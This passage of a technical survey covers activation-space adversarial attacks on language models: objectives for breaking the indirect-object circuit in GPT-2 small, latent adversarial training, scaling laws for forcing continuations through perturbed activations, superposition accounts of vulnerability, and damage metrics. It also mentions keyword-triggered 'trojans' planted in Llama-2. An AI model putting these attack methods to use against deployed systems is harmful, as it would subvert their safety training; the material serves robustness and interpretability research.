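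| Aim | Objective J to maximise | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the correct answer | −log p(Mary) | any other word may replace it |
| Raise a chosen wrong answer | log p(John) | may work by promoting "John" directly |
| Reverse the choice of name | logit(John) − logit(Mary) | both names may become improbable |
| Redirect a head's attention | s(to, John) − s(to, Mary) at head 9.9 | other heads may compensate |
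| Change a head's output | ‖o(h + δ) − o(h)‖² | the gradient is zero at δ = 0 |

The logit difference between the two names is a natural objective here because it measures how strongly the model favors one name over the other, which is what the indirect-object circuit is supposed to determine. The raw logit of "Mary" would be a poor objective because lowering every logit by the same amount reduces it without changing the probabilities. A perturbation that makes the model predict "the" instead of either name may damage something other than this circuit.

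Objectives also differ in the size of their initial gradients. If "Mary" and "John" were the only candidates, a logit difference of 3.5 would give "Mary" a probability of 0.97. The gradient of −log p(Mary) would then be only 3% as large as that of the logit difference, because the model is already confident. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024) combines a "toward" term, which raises the probability of an unwanted answer, with an "away" term based on log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the wanted answer. In the two-name example, the gradient of log(1 − p) would be 97% as large as that of the logit difference, and it would become small only after the correct answer had lost most of its probability.

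Targeting a circuit component requires running the model only as far as that component. For attention, the scores before the softmax are usually a better target than the weights after it, because the weights have almost no gradient when nearly all of a head's attention is already on one token. For a head's output, squared distance increases with change in any direction, including directions that have nothing to do with names. A more specific objective is −(w_Mary − w_John)·o, where o is the head's output and w_Mary and w_John are the unembedding vectors of the two names. Ignoring the final normalisation, this is the head's direct contribution to the logit of "Mary" minus its contribution to the logit of "John", with the sign reversed.

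A search that maximizes squared distance also needs a random start. The distance is at its minimum at δ = 0, so its gradient there is zero and a search that starts there never moves. The KL divergence between the clean and perturbed outputs has the same problem.

A perturbation that disables one component may leave the model's answer unchanged. When name mover head 9.9 stops working, for example, other heads compensate for most of its lost contribution. Comparing an attack on this head with an attack on the logit difference, at the same perturbation budget, would show how much the task depends on the head when the rest of the model can compensate.

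Another way to use a circuit is to compute the gradient through only part of the model, which He et al. do to save computation. They score each MLP neuron by the size of its activation times its gradient, remove the lowest-scoring 25%, and keep all the attention heads. They then compute the perturbation on this smaller model and apply it to the full one. They evaluate the perturbations indirectly, by using them to train a sentiment classifier based on Pythia-1.4B and then attacking the classifier with optimised text.

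With perturbations from the full model, 26% of those text attacks succeeded. With perturbations from the pruned model the figure was 33%, but it rose to 89% with half the neurons removed and to 95% with a random 25% removed. On a spam-detection task, pruning 25% by score improved the outcome, from 26% to 8%. So a perturbation computed on a simplified model can work on the full one, but only if the simplified model keeps the neurons that carry most of the gradient. An attack computed on the 26-head indirect-object circuit alone may not work in GPT-2 small.

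### One perturbation per prompt or one for all

A per-prompt attack solves a separate problem for each prompt and gives the largest damage for a given budget. But each vector may exploit something peculiar to its prompt. A shared perturbation has to raise the average objective over N prompts:

maximise (1/N) Σ_i J_i(δ), where the length of δ is at most ε

The gradient is now the average of the individual gradients, so the parts on which prompts disagree cancel. Suppose, for illustration, that every gradient has length G and every pair has cosine c. The average then has length

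G √(1/N + (1 − 1/N)c)

With many prompts, this approaches G√c. If c is 0.25, a shared vector is about half as effective as per-prompt vectors of the same length, and by the linear estimate it needs to be twice as long to cause the same average damage.

The formula also shows why a shared perturbation needs separate training and test prompts. If the gradients have nothing in common (c = 0), a vector fitted to 10 prompts still achieves about 32% of the per-prompt gain on those prompts, because it contains a little of each gradient. Its expected gain on new prompts is zero. With 100 training prompts, the spurious gain falls to 10%. Repeated steps can overfit the training prompts further, so only results on unseen prompts show whether the perturbation exploits a weakness of the task as a whole.

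For the indirect-object task, the test set should contain names, and ideally sentence templates, that do not appear in training. The vector also has to be applied to the token with the same role in every sentence, such as the second mention of the repeated name, which may be the tenth token in one prompt and the twelfth in another.

The prompts also need to balance the order of the names. The S-inhibition heads carry a signal about where the repeated name first appeared. A shared vector that pushes this signal towards "first" could mislead the model when the repeated name came second, but strengthen the correct answer when it came first. A per-prompt attack can use whichever direction is harmful for each prompt. Elimadi evaluates the task on 1,000 prompts balanced between the two orders, which would expose a vector that works on only half of them.

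Most attacks used in training compute a separate perturbation for each prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues speculate that perturbations shared across prompts might be easier to interpret and better target the main mechanisms behind an output, but they did not test this.

### When the attack fails or misleads

A circuit may appear robust only because the attack was weak. The clearest sign that the search took too few steps is that the objective is still rising when it ends. Doubling the number of steps should then noticeably increase the objective. If restarts end at very different values, the search is getting stuck at local maxima, and the best result may still be well below the true worst case. If the norm of the final δ is less than ε, the steps may also have been too small.

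When gradients vanish, the objective hardly changes from the start of the search. The cause may be an objective with zero gradient at δ = 0, a saturated softmax, or a confident answer whose loss changes too little for low-precision arithmetic to represent. Normalising the gradient restores its length but cannot recover a direction lost to rounding. If an optimised vector does no better than random noise of the same length, that is strong evidence that the search has failed, since even a mediocre gradient should beat a random direction.

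Gradient masking is a related problem in which a model's gradients are uninformative but damaging perturbations still exist. Elimadi checks for it by comparing a single-step attack with a ten-step attack, and accepts an adversarially trained model only if the two losses differ by at most 0.10 nats. A larger gap means the model may look robust only because the single-step attack was weak. Four of six models passed. The check can't detect masking that defeats both attacks. Park and Lee also use AutoAttack, a set of attacks that includes one requiring no gradients.

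A perturbation that overfits to its training prompts has a large effect on them and a much smaller one on the test prompts. Using more training prompts usually narrows this gap. If the gap remains and the effect on the test prompts is no larger than that of a random perturbation, there is probably no single perturbation within this budget that works across the prompts.

The budget ε can also be so large that almost any direction works. The attack then succeeds on every prompt, but so do the random controls, so the optimised direction provides little information about the circuit. To avoid this, researchers can run the attack at several values of ε and plot the damage next to that of the controls. The useful range is where the optimised vector breaks the task and the controls do not.

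When Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed a layer further upstream than usual during training, they had to reduce the perturbation budget, because otherwise the attack became too strong for the model to learn the intended behaviour.

### Training the model to resist

Latent adversarial training (LAT) puts the search for a perturbation inside a training loop. In the notation used earlier, where f is the part of the model before the perturbation and g the part after it, the goal is

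min over θ of Σ_i max over δ_i of L(g(f(x_i) + δ_i), y_i), where each δ_i has length at most ε

The inner maximisation runs PGD with the weights θ fixed. The outer minimisation then holds the perturbations fixed and updates the weights so that the model gives the right answer despite the perturbations. The next batch needs new perturbations because the weights have changed. He et al. estimate that eight PGD steps account for about two-thirds of the computation.

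Casper and colleagues perturbed activations to help models withstand unfamiliar inputs, not to defend them against someone who can edit their activations. They perturbed layer 3 of 24 in DeBERTa-v3-large, a text classifier, and layer 4 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-chat. Early layers generally worked best. They also tried perturbing queries, keys and values in Llama, but perturbing the residual stream gave consistently better results.

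Sheshadri and colleagues perturb four evenly spaced layers at once, each with its own budget, and only at the prompt's token positions. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses a similar setup, with 16 PGD steps and a budget of 6.0 at the embedding and layers 8, 16 and 24. Perturbing several layers at once may suit training, but it makes damage harder to trace to one point in a circuit. The table gives settings from other recent work, including Elimadi's closely related method of perturbing the token embeddings.

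| Source | Model | Where it perturbs | Budget | PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elimadi | GPT-2 small | token embeddings | 5–10% of the mean embedding length | 10 |
| He and colleagues | Pythia-1.4B | layer 4 | 0.5 | 8 |
| He and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-3B | layer 8 | 1.5 | 8 |
| He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | layer 4 | 1.0 | 8 |
| *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* | OLMo-2-7B | layers 6, 14, 22 and 29 | 2.0 | 8 |

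Comparing the absolute budgets across models requires knowing the lengths of the activations. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the perturbation size is hard to interpret or choose in a principled way, and that the results are sensitive to the layer.

LAT often improves robustness, but not reliably. On film-review sentiment with Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues found that it cut the success rate from 97% to 2% for an attack that appends ten optimised tokens, while accuracy on normal text fell from 98% to 95%. On a password-matching task with Pythia-1.4B, the same kind of attack succeeded 88% of the time with LAT, compared with 92% without any defence. The prompts in that task are 12 to 20 tokens long, so ten extra tokens are a large change, and resistance to small internal perturbations did not protect the model against it.

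Casper and colleagues found that LAT did modestly better than training on perturbed embeddings in text classification. They also trained Llama-2 to produce nonsense sentences after certain keywords, behaviors they called "trojans", and tested whether further training would remove them. LAT did better than embedding perturbations on one dataset and worse on another, and in some configurations the training entrenched the trojans. *Same Question, Different Words* reports that its version of LAT raised the win rate on the worst paraphrase of a question by 0.5 to 4 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

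Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-2 to forget the Harry Potter books, using perturbations that pushed the model towards the original text. When a prompt included a summary of the books, the model's familiarity score was 0.039, compared with 0.116 for the same training without LAT and 0.575 for the original model. Its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly, from 0.456 to 0.439. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) also uses targeted perturbations, which push the model towards the wrong completion of personality statements.

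### What adversarial training does to circuits

Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesise that LAT removes the circuitry behind an unwanted behaviour. They say their results support this but do not confirm it, and they leave analysing the mechanisms to future work. One result suggests that removal is incomplete. In experiments on making models forget other material, repeated training on two examples recovered an average of 59.9% of the lost performance after LAT, compared with 74.7% without it.

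*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) found that latent adversarial training at layer 4 of Llama-2-7B concentrated the encoding of refusal, with two components explaining about 75% of the relevant variance. This finding concerns how activations represent refusal and does not identify the heads and connections that produce it.

Elimadi comes closest to directly testing how adversarial training changes a circuit, although the perturbations are at the token embeddings rather than a deeper layer. Elimadi trained a standard copy and six adversarial copies of GPT-2 small from the same checkpoint, on the same billion tokens of web text. The main comparison is between the standard copy and the most robust copy that passed the checks. Both still solved the indirect-object task more than 99% of the time, but the ten-step attack raised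 the loss by 1.642 nats in the standard copy and 0.362 nats in the robust copy.

Elimadi then ranked all 32,491 connections between heads, MLPs and the model's input and output by their estimated effect on the task. The top-ranked connections kept their values from the clean prompt, and the others took values from a corrupted prompt with the names swapped. Faithfulness is the share of the gap between the clean and corrupted logit differences that the retained connections restore. For each faithfulness level, the table shows the smallest circuit that reached it, from a coarse grid of sizes.

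| Faithfulness | Connections, standard copy | Connections, robust copy |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Adversarial training made the circuit smaller only at high levels of faithfulness. The standard copy recovered more of the task from its few hundred strongest connections, but the rest of the task was spread so widely that reaching 95% faithfulness took about half of all connections, compared with about 6% in the robust copy. The advantage at 90% and 95% faithfulness also appeared in the other robust copies that passed the checks and with a second training corpus, where it ranged from twofold to eightfold.

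The robust copy's circuit may be smaller partly because the method ranked its connections more accurately. The method estimates each connection's effect from gradients, and adversarial training tends to make a model's loss more nearly linear, which would make those estimates more accurate. But better estimates alone would not explain why the robust copy did worse at 512 connections. The counts also do not show whether the name mover or S-inhibition heads kept their roles. The robust copy also did worse on another task, predicting a year later than the one in the prompt, where it scored 0.442 compared with 0.671 for the standard copy.

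## How much a perturbed activation can control, and why

Attacks on a circuit usually aim to change a single answer, but a perturbed activation can control much longer text. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, Fort (2025) measured the longest continuation an attacker can force by changing the activations of a few tokens.

### Forcing a chosen continuation

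Fort tested eight models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each run used a context of random tokens and a target continuation of t random tokens, which the model would almost never produce by itself. Fort added a perturbation to the activations of the first a tokens of the context, directly after the embedding layer. He then adjusted the perturbation for 300 steps to lower the average loss on the target tokens, using Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each entry.

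The score for a run is the share of target tokens that the model ranks first. The model predicts each target token with the correct earlier ones in its context (teacher forcing). Short targets score close to 100%, and the score falls as the target grows. Fort fits an S-shaped curve to the scores and defines t_max as the target length where the curve crosses 50%. In Pythia-1.4B, t_max was 124 tokens with one perturbed token, 262 with two, 511 with four and 910 with eight.

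At t_max the model gets only half of the target right, so this is not yet exact control. When a model generates text by itself, one wrong token changes the input for all the later ones. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) optimised a single vector placed in front of the text. In Llama-3.2-1B, vectors that scored 99.0% under teacher forcing reproduced only 0.2% of the text in free generation, because the errors fell almost entirely on the first two tokens. They achieved exact control over long passages by lengthening the target one token at a time and moving on only once every token was right. With this method, one vector made Llama-3.1-8B generate an average of 1,438 tokens of book text without a mistake.

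### The scaling law

Fort's results fit a simple formula:

t_max = κ f a / n

Here a is the number of perturbed tokens, f is the fraction of each activation's entries that the attacker may change, and n is the number of context-target pairs that one shared perturbation must work for at once. The attack multiplier κ is the number of target tokens that one fully perturbed token controls. In Pythia-1.4B, Fort varied a from 1 to 8, f from 1/8 to 1 and n from 1 to 8, and the results stayed close to the predicted line. For example, with n = 8, one perturbed token controlled about 17 tokens in each of eight continuations, or 134 in total.

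The division by n applies because each context has its own unrelated target. A shared perturbation that breaks a circuit has to cause the same kind of failure on every prompt, so its effect does not necessarily shrink by a factor of n.

Fort derives κ by counting bits. An activation with d entries of p bits each contains d·p bits, and choosing one token from a vocabulary of V tokens takes log2 V bits. If the attacker needs χ bits of input for each bit of output, then κ tokens require χ κ log2 V bits. Setting this equal to d·p gives

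κ = d p / (χ log2 V)

Fort calls χ, the number of activation bits needed to control one bit of output, the attack resistance. For a model with width d = 512, p = 16 bits per dimension, a vocabulary of V = 50,000 tokens and χ = 20, the activation at one token contains 512 × 16 = 8,192 bits. Specifying a target token takes log2 V ≈ 15.6 bits, so controlling it takes about 20 × 15.6 = 312 bits of the activation. Perturbing one token's activation can therefore control about 8,192/312 ≈ 26 target tokens. Pythia-70M has the same width and nearly the same vocabulary size, and its measured κ is 24.2.

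| Model | Width d | Attack multiplier κ | Attack resistance χ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |

Fort emphasises how little χ varies among the Pythia models, which differ 40-fold in parameter count. Because Fort calculates χ from κ, the formula fits any single model automatically and can only be tested by comparing χ across models. χ is only roughly constant across them. Three of the models have a width of 2,048, yet their multipliers range from 42.8 to 128.4. In calculating χ, Fort also assumes that all 16 bits of each entry matter. If only 8 affected the output, χ would be half as large.

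*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) gives a further reason to doubt that χ is constant. Kuratov and colleagues also train one vector and place it in front of the text, and their theoretical limit is Fort's formula with χ = 1. On random words, Pythia-1.4B predicted 144 more tokens correctly with the vector than without it, close to Fort's 128. The gain was 295 tokens in Llama-3.2-1B, which has the same width. From these gains, Fort's formula gives χ of about 14.5 for Pythia-1.4B and 6.5 for Llama-3.2-1B.

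Capacity grew almost linearly with the number of vectors, as Fort's law predicts. One vector encoded 512 tokens of book text in Llama-3.2-1B, and 16 vectors encoded 7,168.

All these figures also depend on how well the optimiser works. Kuratov and colleagues fitted 160 tokens of book text into one vector in Pythia-1.4B, and Tarasov and colleagues later fitted an average of 430 in the same model. A measured κ is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker could control, and the corresponding χ is an upper bound.

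### Changed tokens and distant targets

Fort also attacked Pythia-70M by replacing input tokens. Starting from a random 40-token context, the search tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one that gives the lowest loss, and moves to the next position. Forcing one target token took about 12 replacements, two took 17, and four took 33. Averaged over the three cases, κ is 0.12, so an attacker has to replace about eight tokens for each output token they force.

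A perturbed activation therefore controls about 200 times as much text as a replaced token. Counting bits predicts a factor of about 520, since a token carries 15.6 bits and an activation 8,192. The two attacks are closer per bit, with a χ of 8.3 for tokens and 21.7 for activations. Fort attributes the remaining gap to training, which prepared the model to receive tokens, not arbitrary vectors. This per-bit gap may be wider than measured, because a search that fixes one token at a time can miss better combinations.

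The perturbed token can also be far from the text it controls. Fort perturbed the start of the context in Pythia-70M and inserted random tokens between it and the target. The multiplier stayed at about 24 for separations of up to 100 tokens, then fell in proportion to the logarithm of the distance, to about 8 at 2,000 tokens.

### Control without a size limit

Fort left out the projection step of projected gradient descent, so these perturbations had no size limit. Adam changes each entry by roughly the learning rate at every step, so 300 steps at a rate of 0.1 could move an entry by about 30. In one example, with the prompt "A simple math problem: 1 + 2 =", changing 25 of the 1,024 entries for the token "A" makes the model answer "turtle". The largest of these changes is 8.2, and the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation is about 17.7. Changing all 1,024 entries makes the model recite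 a 40-token poem.

If the vector added to an activation can be any size, it can turn that activation into any other. Fort's results therefore show how much an activation can control, but not that small changes are enough. With χ = 20, one activation in GPT-2 small would control about 614 bits of output, and choosing between "Mary" and "John" takes only one bit. Some vector will therefore probably reverse the circuit's answer, but it could be longer than the distance between two real activations.

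All of Fort's detailed measurements also use activations just after the embedding, so they don't show how much an attacker could control from a middle layer, where fewer layers remain to act on the perturbation.

Tarasov and colleagues found that an optimised vector has most of its effect in early layers. They blocked attention to the vector in selected layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Blocking it in the earliest layers sharply reduced the model's ability to reproduce the text. Some late layers attended to the vector far more strongly, but blocking attention to it in any one of them made little difference. The amount of attention a perturbed token receives is therefore a poor guide to which layers it influences the model through.

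The vectors also impaired the model's performance on ordinary tasks. Adding a vector optimised to reproduce the original text, with that text still in the context, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, from 61.9% to 40.8%. Blocking attention to the vector in the first several layers restored the accuracy. On another benchmark, an optimised vector reduced accuracy to almost zero, while a random vector left it nearly unchanged.

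### Explaining the vulnerability by counting dimensions

Fort attributes adversarial vulnerability to a mismatch in dimensions, since the attacker controls many more numbers than the output requires. For example, an image classifier may take 150,528 numbers as input and choose among 1,000 classes. Its input space divides into regions, one for each class. Fort argues in a 2023 preprint that when there are no more classes than dimensions, the regions of all the classes commonly border each other, so a short step from almost any input can reach any class. When there are far more classes than dimensions, most regions cannot border each other.

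Fort tested this idea on language models by changing the size of the output space. Each possible continuation counts as a class, so a target of t tokens is one of V^t classes, where V is the vocabulary size. The attack fails once the target is long enough, and the length at which it fails grows in proportion to the number of entries the attacker controls, as the explanation predicts.

This is weaker support than it may seem, because any system that receives 8,192 bits can select at most 2^8192 different outputs. A limit proportional to the size of the input would therefore be unsurprising whatever made the model vulnerable. The measured limits are 15 to 49 times lower than this maximum, and the theory does not explain why.

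How much an attacker can control also depends on the model's depth. Tarasov and colleagues kept only the first few layers of Qwen3-8B, briefly retrained the shortened model, and measured how many tokens one vector could encode. The average was 119 tokens with one layer, 180 with two, 304 with four, 625 with eight and 774 with all 36. The vector had the same number of dimensions throughout, so the extra capacity came from the added layers' ability to use its contents. In SmolLM2-1.7B, however, the eight-layer version encoded more tokens than the full model.

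Counting dimensions also doesn't show which directions are harmful or how far an activation has to move along them, which are the main questions for small perturbations.

### Explaining it by overlapping features

The other explanation is superposition, the overlap between feature directions that arises when a model represents more features than it has dimensions. Few features are usually active at once, so they interfere little with each other. But an attacker can slightly activate many features so that their interference adds up.

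Suppose a model receives 101 features as separate inputs, compresses them into fewer dimensions, and reads each one back by projecting onto its direction. All directions have length one, and the direction of one feature, the target, has a dot product of 0.1 with each of the other 100. If three of the other features are fully active, they add 0.3 to the target's reading. The model can remove this interference by ignoring any reading of 0.3 or less.

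Now an attacker raises all 100 other inputs by 0.05. Each adds 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 to the target's reading, so together they add 0.5. That exceeds the threshold, so the model detects a feature that is absent. The perturbation has a length of 0.05 × √100 = 0.5. If the 100 changes had random signs, they would mostly cancel and typically change the reading by only about 0.05.

Changing the target's own input by 0.5 would have the same effect on the reading, but it would be a real change in the evidence for that feature. An attacker who may do both can add up to

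0.5 × √(1 + 100 × 0.1²) ≈ 0.71

within the same budget. With 400 overlapping features, the figure would be 1.12. The advantage grows with the number of overlapping features and with the square of their overlap.

The example supports the explanation less well when the attacker perturbs the compressed activation instead of the inputs. The most efficient perturbation then points along the target's own direction, and a vector of length 0.5 adds exactly 0.5 to the target's reading, regardless of the other features. Because of superposition, the same vector also adds 0.05 to the reading for each of the other 100 features. Superposition increases the damage from a perturbation in the residual stream only if later layers combine many such small changes. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that this kind of error can accumulate from layer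 to layer, which would be one way for perturbations to grow with depth.

### Experiments in toy and vision models

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. Making the features active less often leads the network to store more of them, which increases superposition. They trained 30 networks at different levels of sparsity and attacked each with perturbations 10% as long as the average input. Vulnerability rose with the number of features stored per dimension, with a correlation of about 0.99 for an attack derived directly from the network's weights. Arora et al. (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, report that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed.

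Vulnerability dipped when the networks arranged features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, so it depends on the arrangement of features as well as their number.

Gorton and Lewis also tested whether making networks more robust reduces superposition. Adversarial training made the toy networks store fewer features per dimension, and the average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary networks as in the robust ones. In ResNet18, an image classifier, they could not measure superposition directly, so they used the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders as a proxy. The activations of more robust versions were easier to reconstruct. That fits the explanation, but adversarial training could also simplify activations in ways unrelated to overlap between features. In a non-robust version, images altered by projected gradient descent activated 2.8 times as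 many autoencoder features in the last stage as clean images did.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied small networks that choose among k classes after compressing the input into m dimensions. To turn class j into class k, the best perturbation is

δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

where W_e is the matrix that compresses the input, and w_j and w_k are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. Perturbations found by projected gradient descent had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction. But the formula is simply the gradient of the difference between two class scores in a linear network, and it would hold with or without superposition. Arora et al. likewise conclude that the formula alone does not establish superposition as the cause.

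Removing the overlap is a better test. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. An attack counted as successful only if it left the correct answer unchanged. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 75.8% for four, 31.0% for six and 11.1% for eight.

The results for vision transformers are less clear. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the final classification and compared each attack's effect on the other classes with the effect predicted from how much the classes overlapped in that layer. For ten-class images, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Overlap at the final layer therefore helps predict which other classes an attack disturbs. It does not explain why the models are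 vulnerable, because accuracy under attack was 11.5% in the narrowest model and only 13.8% in the widest. Interference in earlier layers could be responsible, but this experiment did not vary it.

None of these experiments used a language model. Language models certainly have overlap, since Llama 3 8B computes scores for more than 128,000 tokens from 4,096 dimensions, but this does not show that attacks depend on it. Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and they only conjecture that their findings apply to large models.

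### Separating the two explanations

The dimension-counting and superposition explanations are compatible because they mostly concern different quantities. Dimension counting gives a limit on how much output an unrestricted vector can determine, while superposition concerns which small changes have large effects. A model could be vulnerable to both kinds of perturbation. A circuit could also fail under a small perturbation for another reason, such as one of its heads dividing attention almost evenly between two names.

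These explanations compete when each is offered as the main reason small perturbations work. Stevinson and colleagues give an example with three classes in two dimensions. The directions for classes 1 and 2 are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so an attack from class 1 to class 2 moves the activation along (−1, 1). If the direction for class 3 is (0.71, 0.71), the score for class 3 does not change. If it is (0.71, −0.71), the score falls by 1.41. Both models have the same number of dimensions and classes, so only the arrangement of the features can explain the difference.

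The explanations also lead to opposite predictions about width. If a model becomes wider while the number of features stays the same, attacks should become easier under one explanation, because the attacker controls more dimensions, and harder under the other, because the features can overlap less.

Researchers could test this by training small transformers on artificial text with known features, varying the models' width and the features' sparsity independently. For each model, they would find the shortest perturbation that reverses an answer, as a fraction of the activation's length. If that fraction changed with sparsity at a fixed width, the number of dimensions could not explain the change. Gorton and Lewis already observed this pattern in their toy networks, where the numbers of inputs and dimensions were fixed. Repeating the test in existing language models is harder because, as they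 acknowledge, no method yet exists for controlling superposition in a real model.

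## Measuring the loss of task performance

After an optimiser finds a perturbation, the experimenter runs the model on test prompts with and without the perturbation and compares the outputs. Reasonable measures of the damage can rank two perturbations differently. The comparison also needs controls, because a model that has stopped working altogether will fail the task too.

### The measures and their weaknesses

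In the table, y is the correct answer, w is a chosen wrong answer, z is a logit, and P and P′ are the next-token distributions of the clean and perturbed runs. D, D′ and D_c are the logit differences of the clean run, the perturbed run and a run on a corrupted prompt.

| Measure | Definition | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of prompts on which y has the highest logit | ignores any change that leaves the top answer in place |
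| Logit difference | z_y − z_w | moves towards zero under almost any general damage |
| Probability of the correct answer | e^(z_y) / Σ_v e^(z_v) | hardly moves while the model is very confident |
| KL divergence | Σ_v P(v) log(P(v)/P′(v)) | counts harmless changes and improvements too |
| Normalised loss | (D − D′) / (D − D_c) | depends on the choice of corrupted prompt |
| Success rate at budget ε | share of initially correct prompts that a perturbation of length at most ε turns wrong | depends on ε and on how good the search is |
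| Smallest budget | length of the shortest δ that turns the answer wrong | a search gives only an upper bound |

Accuracy on the indirect-object task can be strict, requiring "Mary" to outrank every other token, or lenient, requiring it only to outrank "John". The 99.3% reported for GPT-2 small is lenient accuracy. A perturbation that makes "the" the top prediction could reduce strict accuracy to zero and leave lenient accuracy at 100%. Both versions also depend on a threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this can hide a component with a large effect if removing it doesn't quite change the top answer, and can exaggerate the importance of a minor component if removing it is just enough to change the answer.

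They trust the logit difference most when measures disagree. Apart from the effect of the final normalisation, each head contributes additively to the logit difference, so it can show partial damage. But a perturbation that simply scrambles the model also pushes the difference towards zero. A strongly negative value on prompts that balance the names is better evidence that the perturbation redirected the model towards the other name. Checking the two logits separately shows whether the difference fell because the logit for "Mary" decreased or because the logit for "John" increased.

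When there are several wrong answers, the correct answer's logit minus the highest wrong answer's logit is a better measure, because it is negative exactly when the model answers incorrectly. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this margin to study how rewording a multiple-choice question can cause a model to answer incorrectly. In Qwen3-32B, the margin on the original question predicted fairly well which rewordings would cause errors, with a score of 0.869 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A high attack success rate may therefore mean only that the model was already unsure, so it helps to report the margin before the perturbation too.

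When a token's probability is near 100%, large changes in its logit barely change the probability. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) calculates that moving a token from 99% to 99.9999% takes a logit increase of 9.22. A perturbation could undo that entire increase and lower the probability by less than one percentage point. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found that the choice of metric also affects which heads appear to matter. When they patched GPT-2 small using prompts with the names swapped, they identified one of the two negative name movers using probability and both using the logit difference.

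KL divergence is never negative, so damage on one prompt cannot cancel an improvement on another. Changes in logit difference can have either sign, as *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) points out, so a rise of 2 on one prompt and a fall of 2 on another average to zero. But KL divergence also registers changes irrelevant to the task, such as a shift from "the" to "a", and Giglemiani and colleagues found that plots of it tended to obscure plateaus.

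Normalised loss is 0 for the clean run and 1 for the corrupted run. (Zhang and Nanda use the reverse scale, on which 1 means fully restored performance.) Suppose the clean logit difference is 3.5 and the perturbed one is 0. The loss is 0.5 if the corrupted prompt swaps the names and gives −3.5, but about 1 if it uses three unrelated names and gives about 0. A normalised loss therefore means little unless the paper describes the corrupted prompts.

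When calculating any ratio across prompts, it is safer to average before dividing than to average the separate ratios. If two prompts have clean logit differences of 4 and 0.1, and a perturbation lowers each by 1, dividing the average fall by the average clean value gives a loss of 49%. Averaging the two separate percentages, 25% and 1,000%, gives 513%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found the same problem in scores for the indirect-object circuit, where a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

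### An example where the measures disagree

Suppose ten prompts each have a clean logit difference of 3. Perturbation A lowers all ten to 0.5. Perturbation B lowers two to −3 and leaves the other eight unchanged. The table's values hold if the two names are the only possible answers and the corrupted run has a logit difference of −3.

| Measure | A | B | Greater damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean fall in logit difference | 2.5 | 1.2 | A |
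| Normalised loss | 0.42 | 0.20 | A |
| Mean fall in probability of the correct answer | 0.33 | 0.18 | A |
| Mean KL divergence | 0.31 | 0.54 | B |
| Mean rise in −log p(correct) | 0.43 | 0.60 | B |
| Accuracy | 100% | 80% | B |

Perturbation A removes most of the model's preference for the correct name on every prompt but never changes the answer. Perturbation B has no effect on most prompts and completely reverses the preference on the rest. Like accuracy, KL divergence and −log p show a greater loss for B, because they penalise confident errors heavily.

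The logit difference is the right measure of how much a circuit's signal has weakened, and perturbation A is the more interesting one for that question. Accuracy shows how often the perturbed model gets the task wrong. KL divergence is useful for checking whether a perturbation changed the output at all, including in ways the experimenter did not expect. The smallest perturbation budget that makes the model fail measures how close the model is to failing, which the other three metrics do not show.

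### Damage as a function of the budget

A slightly larger budget can reverse the ranking by accuracy. If the damage in the example grows in proportion to the perturbation's length, B flips its two prompts at half the original length, and A flips all ten once it is just over 1.2 times as long. Accuracy at the original length gives no hint of this. A curve over many budgets does, and it is easy to draw once each prompt i has a smallest budget d_i:

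accuracy at budget ε = (1/N) × (number of prompts with d_i > ε)

Prompts that the model already gets wrong have d_i = 0. The area under the whole curve equals the average smallest budget. If some prompts never flip, that average is undefined, and the median is a better summary as long as more than half of the prompts flip.

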